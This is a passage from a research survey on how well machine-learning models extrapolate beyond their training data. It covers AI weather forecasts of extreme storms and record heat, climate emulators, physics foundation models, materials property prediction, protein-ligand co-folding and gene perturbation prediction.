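If the models used this, their errors should have depended on the number of combinations, but they depended mainly on the number of columns in the table. TabPFN-3 had its largest lead on problems with no such combinations, like the pendulum, but those problems were all simple power laws, which may explain the lead. The models also received only numbers, without units such as metres or seconds, so the result is weaker evidence against them than it seems.

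At least two of the models seem to have learned from pretraining to assume noise even where a physical law is exact. Most of these models were trained on artificial tables in which every variable included random noise. When Tenachi and colleagues gave the two TabPFN models data without noise, the ranges that should have contained 80% of the true values contained nearly all of them. The ranges were too wide, apparently because the models still allowed for noise.

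### From a failed probe to a missing law

A model that fails a probe may still have learned a law. In the orbit experiment, Kepler's description gives the shape and orientation of an ellipse and the planet's place on it. If the star's mass is known, this contains the same information as the planet's position and velocity. But the probe's new tasks were weighted sums of Newton's quantities, which are complicated functions of Kepler's, so a network that had learned Kepler's description perfectly could still do badly after 100 examples. It would lack the bias towards Newton's quantities that the probe measures, but it would have learned a law of narrower scope than Newton's.

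The scores also depend on how much fine-tuning the model gets. With 500 Othello examples instead of 100, the pretrained transformer's score for distinguishing boards rose from 0.62 to 0.85, while its score for respecting them fell from 0.70 to 0.58. A model with mediocre scores can still have learned a lot about the board. In a separate test with more training, Vafa and colleagues had transformers report which player had more discs. The pretrained one was right 95.6% of the time, and one without pretraining 75.4%.

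Larger models with broader training might do better, but they may not apply a law even when they can state it. Vafa and colleagues tested three language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3. They gave each model a planet's path and the force at 10 of 450 points, and asked it to predict the force at the other 440. Such models can state Newton's law, yet most of their predictions were poor. The researchers didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, so the models may not have recognised the problem. The test used only five solar systems and provides little evidence about current models.

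The range of tasks in training may matter more than size. Zhang and colleagues prove that a learner that always picks the simplest solution need not recover the hidden variables for a single task, because a direct formula is at least as simple. The orbit network, for example, was trained only to predict positions. With enough related tasks, working out the hidden variables once and reusing them becomes simpler. Real training doesn't always find the simplest solution, but the theorem fits the lamp results, in which models with broad pretraining extrapolated better than networks trained only on lamps.

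Someone who needs to predict forces, though, has little reason to care whether the orbit network contained a hidden law. The network predicted positions almost perfectly but still got the forces wrong after fine-tuning on thousands of solar systems, so its accuracy on positions did not indicate how accurate it would be on forces.

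## Weather, climate and physical simulation

Weather forecasting is a good test of these ideas because learned models run every day alongside models that solve the equations of physics. The learned models now do better in most routine comparisons. But studies published six months apart in 2026 came to opposite conclusions about whether these models also work for weather more extreme than anything in their training data.

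### How a learned model makes a forecast

A physics-based model computes the next state of the atmosphere from equations of motion. A learned model uses a fitted function M with weights θ instead:

x(t + Δt) = M(x(t), θ)

Here x(t) is the state of the atmosphere at time t. In FourCastNet, an early model from Nvidia, the state has 20 variables at each point on a quarter-degree global grid, or about 20 million numbers in total. The step Δt is six hours, so a five-day forecast takes 20 steps, and each step after the first starts from the output of the one before.

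Most of these models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) that combines observations with a physics-based model. Its data for 1979 to 2015 contain about 54,000 atmospheric states, one every six hours. These include many examples of ordinary weather, but not every storm or heatwave that could happen. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) call an event a "gray swan" if it is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example. Global warming adds to the problem because heat records over land now fall several times more often than they would in a stable climate, according to Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond the record*.

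Each weather state consists of 20 million numbers, so practically every future state lies outside the convex hull of the training data, and the hull can't be used to pick out the new cases. Researchers have instead removed one kind of event from the training data or looked for values beyond the local record.

### Training without strong cyclones

Sun and colleagues trained FourCastNet on five versions of the data. They measured a tropical cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. In ERA5, a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) roughly corresponds to Category 3 or higher on the five-point hurricane scale.

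| Version | Removed from the training data |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| Random | A quarter of the data, but no strong cyclones |
| No strong cyclones | Every state with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, also a quarter of the data |
| No Western Pacific | The same, but only for storms in the Western Pacific |
| No North Atlantic | The same, but only for storms in the North Atlantic |

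The researchers trained five networks on each version, from different random starting weights, and tested all 25 on the 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. They defined these storms as those with a pressure below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. Each network made 51 forecasts per storm from slightly different starting conditions.

Hurricane Lee in 2023 is a typical example. Its winds increased by 140 km/h in a day. Almost all of the 255 forecasts from the full version, and from the random version, reached Category 5, about a day late. The networks trained without strong tropical cyclones predicted that Lee would weaken, then slowly recover. Sun and colleagues report in a later summary that the pressure in these networks' forecasts stayed above 980 hPa for five days, while the pressure in ERA5 fell to about 960 hPa.

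The other storms gave the same result. When a forecast began a day before the storm reached 988 hPa, these networks had some skill for the first day, but then the predicted storm almost stopped strengthening. When the forecast began a day after that point, they predicted that the storm would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down. The random version did about as well as the full one, so the smaller amount of data doesn't explain the failure.

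Ordinary tests did not reveal the problem. The networks trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate as the others on global weather, tropical weather and Category 1 and 2 storms. They also predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well, because a cyclone's path depends mostly on the large-scale winds around it, which are not rare.

The experiment's design may exaggerate the failure somewhat. Sun and colleagues also had to remove the two six-hourly states before each strong cyclone, because part of the training involves predicting two steps ahead. In the remaining data, no tropical storm fell below 988 hPa within the next 12 hours, so the networks may have learned that storms don't deepen past that pressure. The real archive doesn't leave out the hours before a record storm. But this doesn't fully explain why the networks also weakened storms that were already below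 988 hPa when the forecast began.

### Learning from storms elsewhere

These networks' training data contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but those storms didn't help. Storms outside the tropics get their energy from temperature differences between air masses, while tropical cyclones get theirs from rising moist air, so pressure and wind are related differently in the two kinds of storm. A check that every variable was within its global training range would have missed the problem.

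Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. The networks trained without strong Western Pacific storms predicted strengthening for all the Western Pacific storms in the test, often to well below 970 hPa. On 3 of the 13 storms, they did about as well as the full version. The networks trained without strong North Atlantic storms also did much better in the North Atlantic than those trained without strong cyclones anywhere. The networks could instead have learned that strong storms happen only in certain places, since the location can be inferred from the inputs.

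Both sets of networks still did worse than the full version. This may be because they had fewer strong storms to learn from, especially without the Western Pacific, which accounted for about half of the states removed in the global version.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a physical law. Away from the surface, the winds around a tropical cyclone approximately satisfy

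g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

where Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r is the distance from the storm's centre, V is the speed of the wind around it, g is the strength of gravity and f reflects the Earth's rotation. The storms in ERA5 satisfy this equation. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts did not, whether or not the network had trained on strong cyclones. The full version predicted the storms' strength fairly well all the same, so violating this law can't be what made the other version fail. It also means that a good forecast of pressure doesn't guarantee a consistent picture of the storm.

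The researchers expect other learned models to have the same limits, since they also learn to map one state to the next. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiment covers only one model and one kind of extreme weather. Training FourCastNet 25 times was feasible because it needs relatively little compute, while newer models need much more.

### Record heat, cold and wind

To test newer models, researchers have mostly used real events that broke records after the training data ended. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues published the first large comparison, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, in April 2026. Earlier studies of single events had given mixed results. As Zhang and colleagues summarise them, learned models forecast the 2021 North American winter storm well but did worse than ECMWF's physics-based model on that year's Pacific Northwest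 heatwave.

The new comparison tested GraphCast and two Chinese models, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, against HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. A record was any temperature or wind speed on land more extreme than any value for that place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although a single heatwave could produce many heat records at neighbouring places and times.

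Over all the weather of 2020, all three learned models had smaller wind errors than HRES at nearly all lead times (how far ahead a forecast is made), and all but Pangu-Weather had smaller temperature errors at most lead times. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than the learned models at almost all lead times, with the largest gap in the first few days. The results for 2018 were similar.

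The learned models mostly predicted temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and the error grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken. They also predicted too few records. Zhang and colleagues describe this pattern as a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data, which resembles the drift towards average predictions described earlier. They conclude that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

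### What a single forecast means

Two studies from October 2026 dispute that conclusion. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, point out that the three learned models and HRES predict different things. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of all outcomes still possible, whereas HRES simulates one of those outcomes, which may be more extreme than the average.

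Suppose a perfect forecaster knows that the temperature in three days will follow a normal distribution with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and that the local record is 40°C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 38°C. The temperature exceeds the record in 16% of such cases and averages about 41°C in them, so the forecast is about 3°C too low on average. In cases that beat the record by at least 2°C, it is 4.7°C too low on average. An error that grows with the margin above the record is therefore not evidence that a model's forecasts are capped.

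Zhang and colleagues knew about this problem and also ran tests that count false alarms, and HRES won those too. But their main comparison followed the usual practice of scoring the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, its estimate of the atmosphere's state at the start of each forecast. They also scored operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against that same analysis, and HRES still had smaller errors on the records. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid and scored all the models against both references. On heat and cold records two days ahead, all three learned models had smaller errors than HRES when scored against ERA5, but larger errors when scored against the operational analysis. HRES had smaller errors against both references only for wind records.

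Both October studies then compared ensembles, which are sets of forecasts for the same day. An ensemble assigns a probability to a record even if its average stays below the record. The score that Van Velthoven and colleagues used for heat is

∫ [F(z) − 1{x ≤ z}]² dz, for z from the record upwards

F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature is at most z, x is the actual temperature, and 1{x ≤ z} is 1 if x is at most z and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If no record occurs, any probability the forecast gave to a record worsens the score, so a model can't improve its score by always predicting extremes.

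One study tested four learned ensembles against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on the weather of 2022, using ERA5 as the reference. Two days ahead, the learned ensembles scored 18% to 34% better for heat records and 34% to 41% better for cold records. Ten days ahead, their advantage shrank to 2% to 10% for heat and 9% to 17% for cold. For wind two days ahead, three of the learned ensembles scored 16% to 19% better, while GenCast-mini, a small version of a Google DeepMind model, scored 29% worse.

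For heat that beat the record by at least two standard deviations of the local yearly extremes, the learned ensembles' advantage over the physics-based one two days ahead grew to between 55% and 62%. They improved mainly by raising fewer false alarms, since the physics-based ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. There were only 28 actual cases, counting each place and time separately, and in those the full forecasts of Google's WeatherNext 2 scored 18% worse than the physics-based ones. For equally extreme cold, WeatherNext 2 did better on the actual events too, with a score (lower is better) about half that of the physics-based ensemble.

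Wessel and colleagues tested two learned models, WeatherNext 2 and a version of GenCast, on heat in 2022, with the operational analysis as the reference. On a standard score for probability forecasts, the models were 24% and 21% better than the physics-based ensemble at predicting three days ahead whether a record would be broken. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's figure to 9–16%, so much of this difference arose because its forecasts were too close together. Even after the correction, the learned models were better at predicting which records would be broken. Measurements from weather stations confirmed the results.

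These studies refute the general claim that learned models can't forecast beyond local records, though the evidence is weaker for wind. Van Velthoven and colleagues also cite Biegert and colleagues (2026), who found that even the original three models' forecasts often contain more information about extremes than HRES forecasts do, after statistical correction for each model's systematic errors.

These results are consistent with the cyclone experiment. A temperature that breaks the record in one town may be common a few hundred kilometres away, and a global model has trained on data from both places. Forecasting a local record can therefore be like forecasting a strong Pacific storm after training on strong Atlantic ones. Zhang and colleagues mention the unprecedented rainfall in Dubai in 2024, which GraphCast predicted well, possibly because similar extremes had occurred in other regions.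 Tests on local records don't isolate the harder case of an event without precedent anywhere in the training data.

### Good tracks and weak winds

Forecasts of real cyclones show the same contrast between a storm's path and its strength. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested three learned ensembles on 178 cyclones. For 41 storms from 2025, they compared the probability each ensemble gave to the area where the storm actually was. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, beat the physics-based ensemble on about 90% of these storms, and GenCast did so on 78%. FGN was also better at locating the strongest winds, but both learned models tended to underestimate their strength, while the physics-based ensemble came closer.

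This weakness may come from the training data rather than from a failure to extrapolate. ERA5 itself underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, so a model that reproduces ERA5 perfectly will do the same, and training on more data with the same bias would not correct the error. Even after further training on the operational analysis, which contains stronger winds, FGN and GenCast produced wind speeds close to those in ERA5.

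Unusual cyclone tracks can also be difficult for AI weather models to predict. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall between 2020 and 2024, but did worse on rare sudden turns such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

Google's WeatherNext Cyclone, a newer specialised model, narrows the gap on strength. Brian Tang and colleagues at the University at Albany tested it on 385 storms between June 2022 and May 2026. 商傳媒's *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方* (2026) reports that it beat the US government's hurricane models at predicting both path and strength one to five days ahead. It was also at least as reliable as existing tools at predicting rapid strengthening, with fewer false alarms. But it still tended to underestimate the storms' peak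 strength, and its range of predictions was too narrow.

### Climates outside the record

A climate emulator is a fast substitute for a physics-based climate model, which can take a long time to run for each scenario. The emulator learns from simulations the climate model has already run and predicts temperature and rainfall from greenhouse gas and aerosol emissions. Future emissions can lie far outside the historical range, so emulators usually train on simulations of several possible futures. A test on one of those futures, or a similar one, is weak evidence of how well the emulator extrapolates.

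Agana Navarro, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts*, avoided this by training three emulators only on simulations of 1850 to 2014. They then tested them on a low-emission and a high-emission future, both up to 2100. ClimaX is a foundation model that had already trained on many historical climate simulations, while U-Net and ConvLSTM are simpler networks. This is how much their errors changed in the high-emission future, compared with held-out data from 1850 to 2014, for simulations from two climate models:

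| Emulator | Temperature error | Rainfall error |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net | −3.9% and −2.7% | +7.2% and +4.7% |
| ConvLSTM | −4.6% and −3.4% | +6.7% and +3.5% |
| ClimaX | +8.2% and +6.3% | +8.4% and +6.9% |

The foundation model had the smallest errors in every test but lost the most accuracy when the emissions changed. Rainfall predictions became less accurate in all three emulators. The researchers suggest that temperature was easier to predict because it follows carbon dioxide fairly directly, while rainfall depends on local thresholds.

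An increase of 8% is small for such a large change in climate, but these emulators' errors on the historical data were already three to five times those of the best emulators. A model that has learned little about the climate has little accuracy to lose, so we can't tell from these percentages how a good emulator would do.

One reason to build emulators is that they need little compute to simulate thousands of years, which should contain many rare storms. Sun and colleagues warn that if an emulator can't produce storms stronger than those in its training data, a longer simulation won't give reliable estimates of how often such storms occur. Their experiment makes this plausible for tropical cyclones, but they didn't test an emulator.

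### One model for many equations

Weather models learn about a single system, but developers of physics foundation models hope to train one network on many kinds of simulation, such as flowing liquids, spreading chemicals and waves, and then reuse it for new ones. In *Towards a Physics Foundation Model* (2025), Wiesner and colleagues reported that GPhyT had some success predicting systems absent from its training by inferring their behaviour from the preceding frames.

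Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, examined GPhyT and four other architectures (DPOT, MORPH, MPP and Poseidon). They simulated eight kinds of dynamics, varying the complexity of the starting pattern and the time between frames, which they changed by skipping frames of the same simulation. Five settings of each variable gave 25 test regimes, of which only three appeared in training. The models received five frames and predicted the next ten.

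| Test regime | Average error | Average ratio to error on familiar regimes |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.225 | 1.00 |
| New combination of familiar settings | 0.282 | 2.57 |
| Starting pattern outside the training range | 0.287 | 2.55 |
| Time between frames outside the training range | 0.428 | 4.75 |
| Both outside the training range | 0.419 | 4.75 |

A model that predicted zero everywhere would have an error of 1. The ratios in the last column are larger than those you would get by dividing the average errors, because Chu and colleagues calculated a ratio for each model and each kind of dynamics before averaging. If a model is almost perfect on a familiar regime, even a small error elsewhere produces a very large ratio. The median ratio for an unfamiliar time between frames was only 1.9.

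Skipping frames had a large effect even though it leaves the physical law unchanged. A model that had inferred the law and the time step from the first five frames could have adjusted. New starting patterns were much less of a problem, and for some dynamics a change of regime even reduced the error.

Pretraining did not consistently help. Chu and colleagues compared pretrained models with networks of the same size and design that started from random weights, and trained both on the benchmark's data. The pretrained model was worse in 15 of the 40 pairings of architecture and type of dynamics. Pretraining reduced Poseidon's error by 38% on one type of dynamics but roughly tripled it on another. Larger pretrained models were not always better either. The largest of three sizes was best in 23 of the 40 pairings, and the smallest did better in a quarter of its comparisons with a larger model.

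Training on a more complex mixture of the same three regimes slightly reduced the average error everywhere. The error for an unfamiliar time between frames fell from 0.436 to 0.424. The ratio of that error to the error on familiar regimes rose from 4.33 to 4.98, which Chu and colleagues count as worse robustness. An engineer would usually care more about the error itself. The experiment provides little evidence about the benefit of broader data, because none of the mixtures added a new regime.

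Even on familiar regimes, a low error on the first predicted frame didn't guarantee a stable forecast. DPOT had the smallest average first-frame error, 0.019, but its average error over ten frames was typically about four times its first-frame error. Poseidon's average first-frame error was larger, at 0.072, but its ratio was only about two. MORPH's was about nine. Across all the models and dynamics, first-frame error was almost unrelated to how quickly errors grew, so someone who needs a long simulation has to test the model over the full length of that simulation.

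## Molecules, materials and cells

Chemists and biologists often turn to a model because nobody has yet made or measured what they are looking for, such as a battery material more stable than any known one or a drug for a protein that no existing drug binds. Teruyasu Mizoguchi, a materials scientist at the University of Tokyo, calls materials discovery "inherently an extrapolation problem" in Wanjek's *Teaching AI to Venture into Uncharted Chemical Territory* (2026). A test score is a poor guide to how well a model will do in such a search unless the test cases are new in the same way as the materials or drugs people hope to find.

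### How the choice of test changes the score

Sugiura and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning*, held back test cases in four ways from one collection of 9,024 layered compounds. Each compound has a host, such as graphite, with atoms of another element between its layers. The task was to predict the formation energy, the energy change when a material forms from pure elements. Materials with lower formation energies are more stable.

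They compared CGCNN, a neural network that treats a crystal as a graph of neighbouring atoms, with their own method, decoupled transfer learning. They trained all of CGCNN on the task. Decoupled transfer learning instead takes internal features from three networks already trained on small molecules attached to surfaces. It leaves those networks unchanged and fits only a simple regression from their features to the energy.

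| Test compounds | CGCNN error | Decoupled error |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.063 | 0.055 |
| Hosts absent from training | 0.120 | 0.099 |
| Energies outside the training range | 0.378 | 0.205 |
| New hosts and new energies | 0.308 | 0.199 |

The errors are in electronvolts per atom. CGCNN's error was six times as large on compounds with extreme energies as on a random selection. The energy test selects compounds by the value the model must predict, so some of them may closely resemble training compounds in structure. The last test was no harder than the third, probably because it held out every compound of any host with at least one high-energy compound, and many of the held-out compounds had ordinary energies.

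Sugiura and Mizoguchi also split the data by date, training on alloys that were in the Materials Project, a public database, in 2018 and testing on alloys added by 2021. The highest energy was 1.575 in the training data and 4.416 among the new alloys. For new alloys within the training range, CGCNN had an error of 0.332 and the decoupled method 0.151. For those above it, the errors were 2.778 and 0.881. The published figures imply that only about 9% of the new alloys were above the range, so an average over all of them mostly reflects the easier cases.

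The decoupled method is a clear improvement, but its error was still almost six times as large above the range as within it. The regression alone doesn't explain the gain, because the same kind of regression had an error of 2.262 above the range when it used conventional hand-designed features instead of the pretrained ones. As in Xu and colleagues' gravity experiment, good features made extrapolation easier.

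Randomly selected test cases can make even a useless model look good. In *MIRAGE*, Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay (2026) trained a model to predict how strongly small molecules bind to proteins, but gave it information only about the protein, so it couldn't distinguish between molecules binding to the same protein. Its predictions still had a correlation of about 0.64 with the measurements on randomly selected test cases, because proteins of the same family appeared in training. When they held back whole protein families, the correlation fell to between 0.25 and 0.33.

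### When a new element is not really new

Holding back a whole category doesn't guarantee a hard test either. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) built more than 700 tests from three databases of computed materials. Each test withheld from the training data every material with a certain feature, such as a chemical element or a type of crystal symmetry.

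Most of the tests were easy. When one element at a time was left out of the training data, a graph network called ALIGNN achieved an R² above 0.95 on 85% of the tests using the Materials Project. A much simpler model made of decision trees did so on 68%. Tests that left out a type of symmetry were even easier, since a slight distortion can change a crystal's symmetry while leaving its structure almost the same.

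The choice of inputs explains much of this success. Most of the models received each element as a list of properties, such as its electronegativity and its place in the periodic table, so the properties of an element missing from training can still fall between those of elements that were included. A language model that received elements as words did worst on most of the left-out elements, even though it did well when the test data were selected at random.

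To check whether the test materials were really unfamiliar, Li and colleagues measured the density of training data around them in a map of the models' features. When magnesium was left out of training, 76% of the magnesium compounds were still in well-covered regions. When oxygen was left out, 87% of the oxygen compounds were outside such regions, and R² was close to 0 for those compounds but above 0.9 for some of the rest. In 2023, Merchant and colleagues had described large models' success on materials with five or more elements, after training on simpler ones, as an emergent ability. On Li and colleagues' map, 92% of such materials were in well-covered regions, so that test mostly measured interpolation.

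The percentages are rough, because the map has only two dimensions and the researchers had to choose where to set the boundary. But the failures don't depend on the map, since all the models did badly when hydrogen, fluorine or oxygen was missing from the training data. More data of the same kind could make this worse. In the largest database, increasing the training set from 10,000 to a million materials, all without hydrogen, raised ALIGNN's error on hydrogen compounds fivefold. The experiment didn't test whether adding hydrogen compounds would help.

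The decoupled method's failures also show that the list of elements in the training data can be a poor guide to what is new to a model. Its predictions were poor for hosts made of yttrium and oxygen. Yttrium was in the pretraining data of the three networks, but few of the layered compounds contained it. Lithium was missing from pretraining but common among the layered compounds, and the predictions for it were good. The predictions for graphite failed because it was the only electrically neutral host, so its type of bonding was new even though the data contained plenty of carbon. Interatomic models can fail in a similar way when an atom's surroundings differ from those in the training data, as the large force errors of the GRACE model showed.

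### Where a drug molecule binds

Co-folding models predict the joint three-dimensional structure of a protein and a small molecule, called a ligand, from the protein's sequence and the ligand's chemical formula. The best known is AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs. Drug designers use these models to find a ligand's pose, meaning its position and orientation in a pocket of the protein.

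Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models on 2,600 structures released after the models' training data ended. They scored each structure's similarity to the closest training example by how much the binding pockets and ligand poses overlapped. All four models did worse as similarity fell. About 75% of the ligands had similarity scores above 50 out of 100, so a test on all newly released structures would mostly measure performance on familiar ones. A common rule that counts proteins as different if their sequences are less than 40% identical also missed many similar pockets.

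A conventional docking program, which searches for the pose with the best estimated energy, did about equally well at every level of similarity to the training data when given the correct protein structure, so the unfamiliar structures were not physically harder. For the most familiar cases, copying the pose from the closest training example placed the ligand almost as accurately as AlphaFold 3 did.

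More data did not solve the problem for Boltz-2, which had over 25,000 more structures available for training than its predecessor, Boltz-1. More of the test structures resembled its training data than Boltz-1's, but at the same level of similarity it did no better.

Later open models still have this weakness. Jang, Kim and Ahn (2026), in *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations*, report these success rates:

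| Model | FoldBench, a general test | Least familiar structures |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 61.2% | 28.9% |
| Protenix-v1 | 62.7% | 21.1% |
| ESMFold2 | 64.3% | 27.8% |

The right-hand column uses the low-similarity part of the test by Škrinjar and colleagues. On that part, combining the internal features of four models raised ESMFold2's success rate to only 28.9%, the same as AlphaFold 3's.

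Proprietary models have made more progress. Isomorphic Labs (2026) reports that its drug design system IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the least familiar structures in the same test. In one case, it correctly placed a ligand in a pocket that is hidden until something binds there. In November 2026, SimpleX released Tetra-1, which combines reasoning in words with predicted structures. 机器之心's *语言模型推理折叠蛋白质* (2026) reports that Tetra-1 beat both AlphaFold 3 and IsoDDE on new structures without known relatives.

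These results show that learned models can get past AlphaFold 3's limits on unfamiliar structures, but not how. Scientific American notes that scientists building open tools can only guess how IsoDDE works, so they can't tell whether it benefits from broader data, built-in physics or something else.

### New ligands in a familiar pocket

AlphaFold 3 can also do well on new ligands when its training data include the protein. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 489 unpublished structures of ligands bound to Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. AlphaFold 3 and another model, Chai-1, placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 ångströms of the correct pose, compared with 40% for a docking program. Their success hardly depended on how chemically similar the ligand was to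 those in the training data.

The two studies measured similarity differently, so this result may not contradict the previous findings. Kim and colleagues compared only the ligands, while the other study compared pockets and poses. Up to 326 of the Kim team's other Mac1 ligands were public before training ended, so the pocket and the usual ways of binding to it were familiar. A ligand with new chemistry can still bind in a familiar way, and the measure based on pockets and poses would count it as similar. The Kim study is good evidence that co-folding helps with a drug project already under way, but weaker evidence that it helps with a protein nobody has studied.

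AlphaFold 3 mostly missed changes in the protein itself. In 20 of the experiments, a loop of Mac1 had moved to open the pocket, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these movements. It predicted only 4 of 19 flips in part of the protein's backbone. It still placed many of the ligands correctly, which suggests it relied more on familiar patterns of binding than on a detailed physical model of the pocket.

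A familiar pattern can also mislead a model. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, altered the pocket where the protein CDK2 binds ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells. They replaced all 11 amino acids whose side chains touch the ATP. They also ran physical simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay bound:

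| Replacement | Time bound in simulation |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Glycine, which leaves the pocket almost bare | 42% |
| Phenylalanine, which fills it with bulky rings | 0% |
| Amino acids with very different properties | 0% |

All four co-folding models kept the ATP in place after the glycine change, which the simulation suggests wasn't unreasonable. The other two changes provide stronger evidence of failure. Two models left the ATP entirely inside the pocket even after phenylalanine had filled it, and some predictions had overlapping atoms. When Masters and colleagues made the same kinds of change to 285 other protein–ligand structures, more than half of the poses that AlphaFold 3 had originally predicted correctly stayed the same.

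Some researchers suspect that the models rely too heavily on related proteins. Before making a prediction, most of these models receive an alignment, a list of matching sequences that a search has found in related proteins. A few mutations barely change which relatives the search finds, so the model gets nearly the same information as it did for the original protein.

Removing the alignments could worsen predictions for unfamiliar proteins, however, even though the alignments may keep a model from responding to mutations. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues ran Boltz-2 with and without them on 50 proteins from families with a single known structure and 50 from very well-studied families. Adding the alignments raised the success rate from 2% to 46% on the single-structure families and left it at 66% on the well-studied ones.

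### Cells with altered genes

Biologists can switch a gene on or off and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. They can't test every pair of genes this way, so several groups have trained foundation models on data from millions of cells, hoping to predict the results of new experiments.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models and two other neural networks with very simple rules. In their first test, the models trained on experiments that activated 100 single genes and 62 pairs, and then predicted the results for 62 other pairs. The simplest useful rule adds the effects of the two genes:

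prediction for A and B = result for A + result for B − result for unaltered cells

Each result is the logarithm of the other genes' activity. The same rule gave the price of the blue square, and it doesn't use the training data on pairs. Every neural network had a larger error than this rule.

Adding works well here because most effects are additive. Only about 4% of the measurements differed clearly from the sum. But those exceptions are a large part of the reason to want a more complex model, and none of the networks identified them better than a rule that always predicts no change from unaltered cells.

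In the second test, the models had to predict the effects of altering genes that were never altered in the training data. None of the neural networks consistently beat a simple linear model, or even a rule that always predicts the average result from training. Pretraining on cells without altered genes helped only slightly. A linear model did best when it was pretrained on the same kind of experiment in another type of cell, because that data included examples of what happens when a gene is altered.

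Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) also report, in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, that a simple method beat the best neural networks. *Systema* (2025) finds that simple averages did about as well as three leading models on ten datasets.

One reply is that the usual error measures are badly calibrated, because they can give a good score to a prediction with no useful information. If most altered genes cause a similar stress response, for example, predicting the average result for every gene will produce small errors, but it can't help a biologist choose which gene to alter. A model that captures some of the differences between genes could be more useful, even if its average error is larger.

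This objection is fair for the comparison with the average, but less fair for the test on pairs, where Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues looked specifically for departures from the sum and got the same overall result with several other measures. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (2026), a review, cites newer comparisons that use measures on which foundation models do better, and describes the question as open.

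The 2026 evidence doesn't settle the question. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* (2026) reports that a method without a neural network did at least as well as specialised deep models on four datasets. But it tested a different task, predicting how a new group of cells responds to a treatment already tested on other groups.

### Ranking candidates and relying on predictions

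A prediction that is wrong as a number can still help a laboratory decide what to test first. Suppose a model's predictions follow

prediction = a + b × true value + random error

with b above zero. The numbers a and b can make every prediction badly wrong, but they don't change the order of the candidates. Only the random error does. If the laboratory measures some candidates, it can estimate a and b and correct the rest.

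Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used Boltz-2 to predict the potency of 202 ligands of the protein Mac1. The predictions had a correlation of 0.6 with the measurements, high enough to be useful for ranking. But the predicted concentration needed for a given effect was typically wrong by a factor of about 15, mostly because the model overestimated the ligands' potency. Predicting the average potency for every ligand would have reduced the typical error to a factor of about 5. A linear correction reduced Boltz-2's error to a factor of about 3.5, but the correction requires measurements of similar ligands.

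Even the ranking can fail on less familiar proteins. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues tested Nesso-1, another model that predicts binding strength. Its correlation with measurements was about 0.5 for the best-studied protein families but about 0.1 for the least studied. On families with at most five known structures, a simple decision-tree model that hadn't trained on the family being tested had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.32 for Nesso-1.

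A laboratory also needs to separate molecules that bind from those that don't. Kim and colleagues used results from three earlier drug searches in which chemists had tested molecules selected by docking. The table gives each method's AUC for telling active molecules from inactive ones. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Target | Molecules tested | Docking | Boltz-2 strength | AlphaFold 3 confidence |
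|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ₂ receptor | 506 | 78.8% | 83.8% | 56.1% |
| AmpC β-lactamase | 1,293 | 76.5% | 68.1% | 60.5% |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | 541 | About 71% | About 71% | 46.4% |

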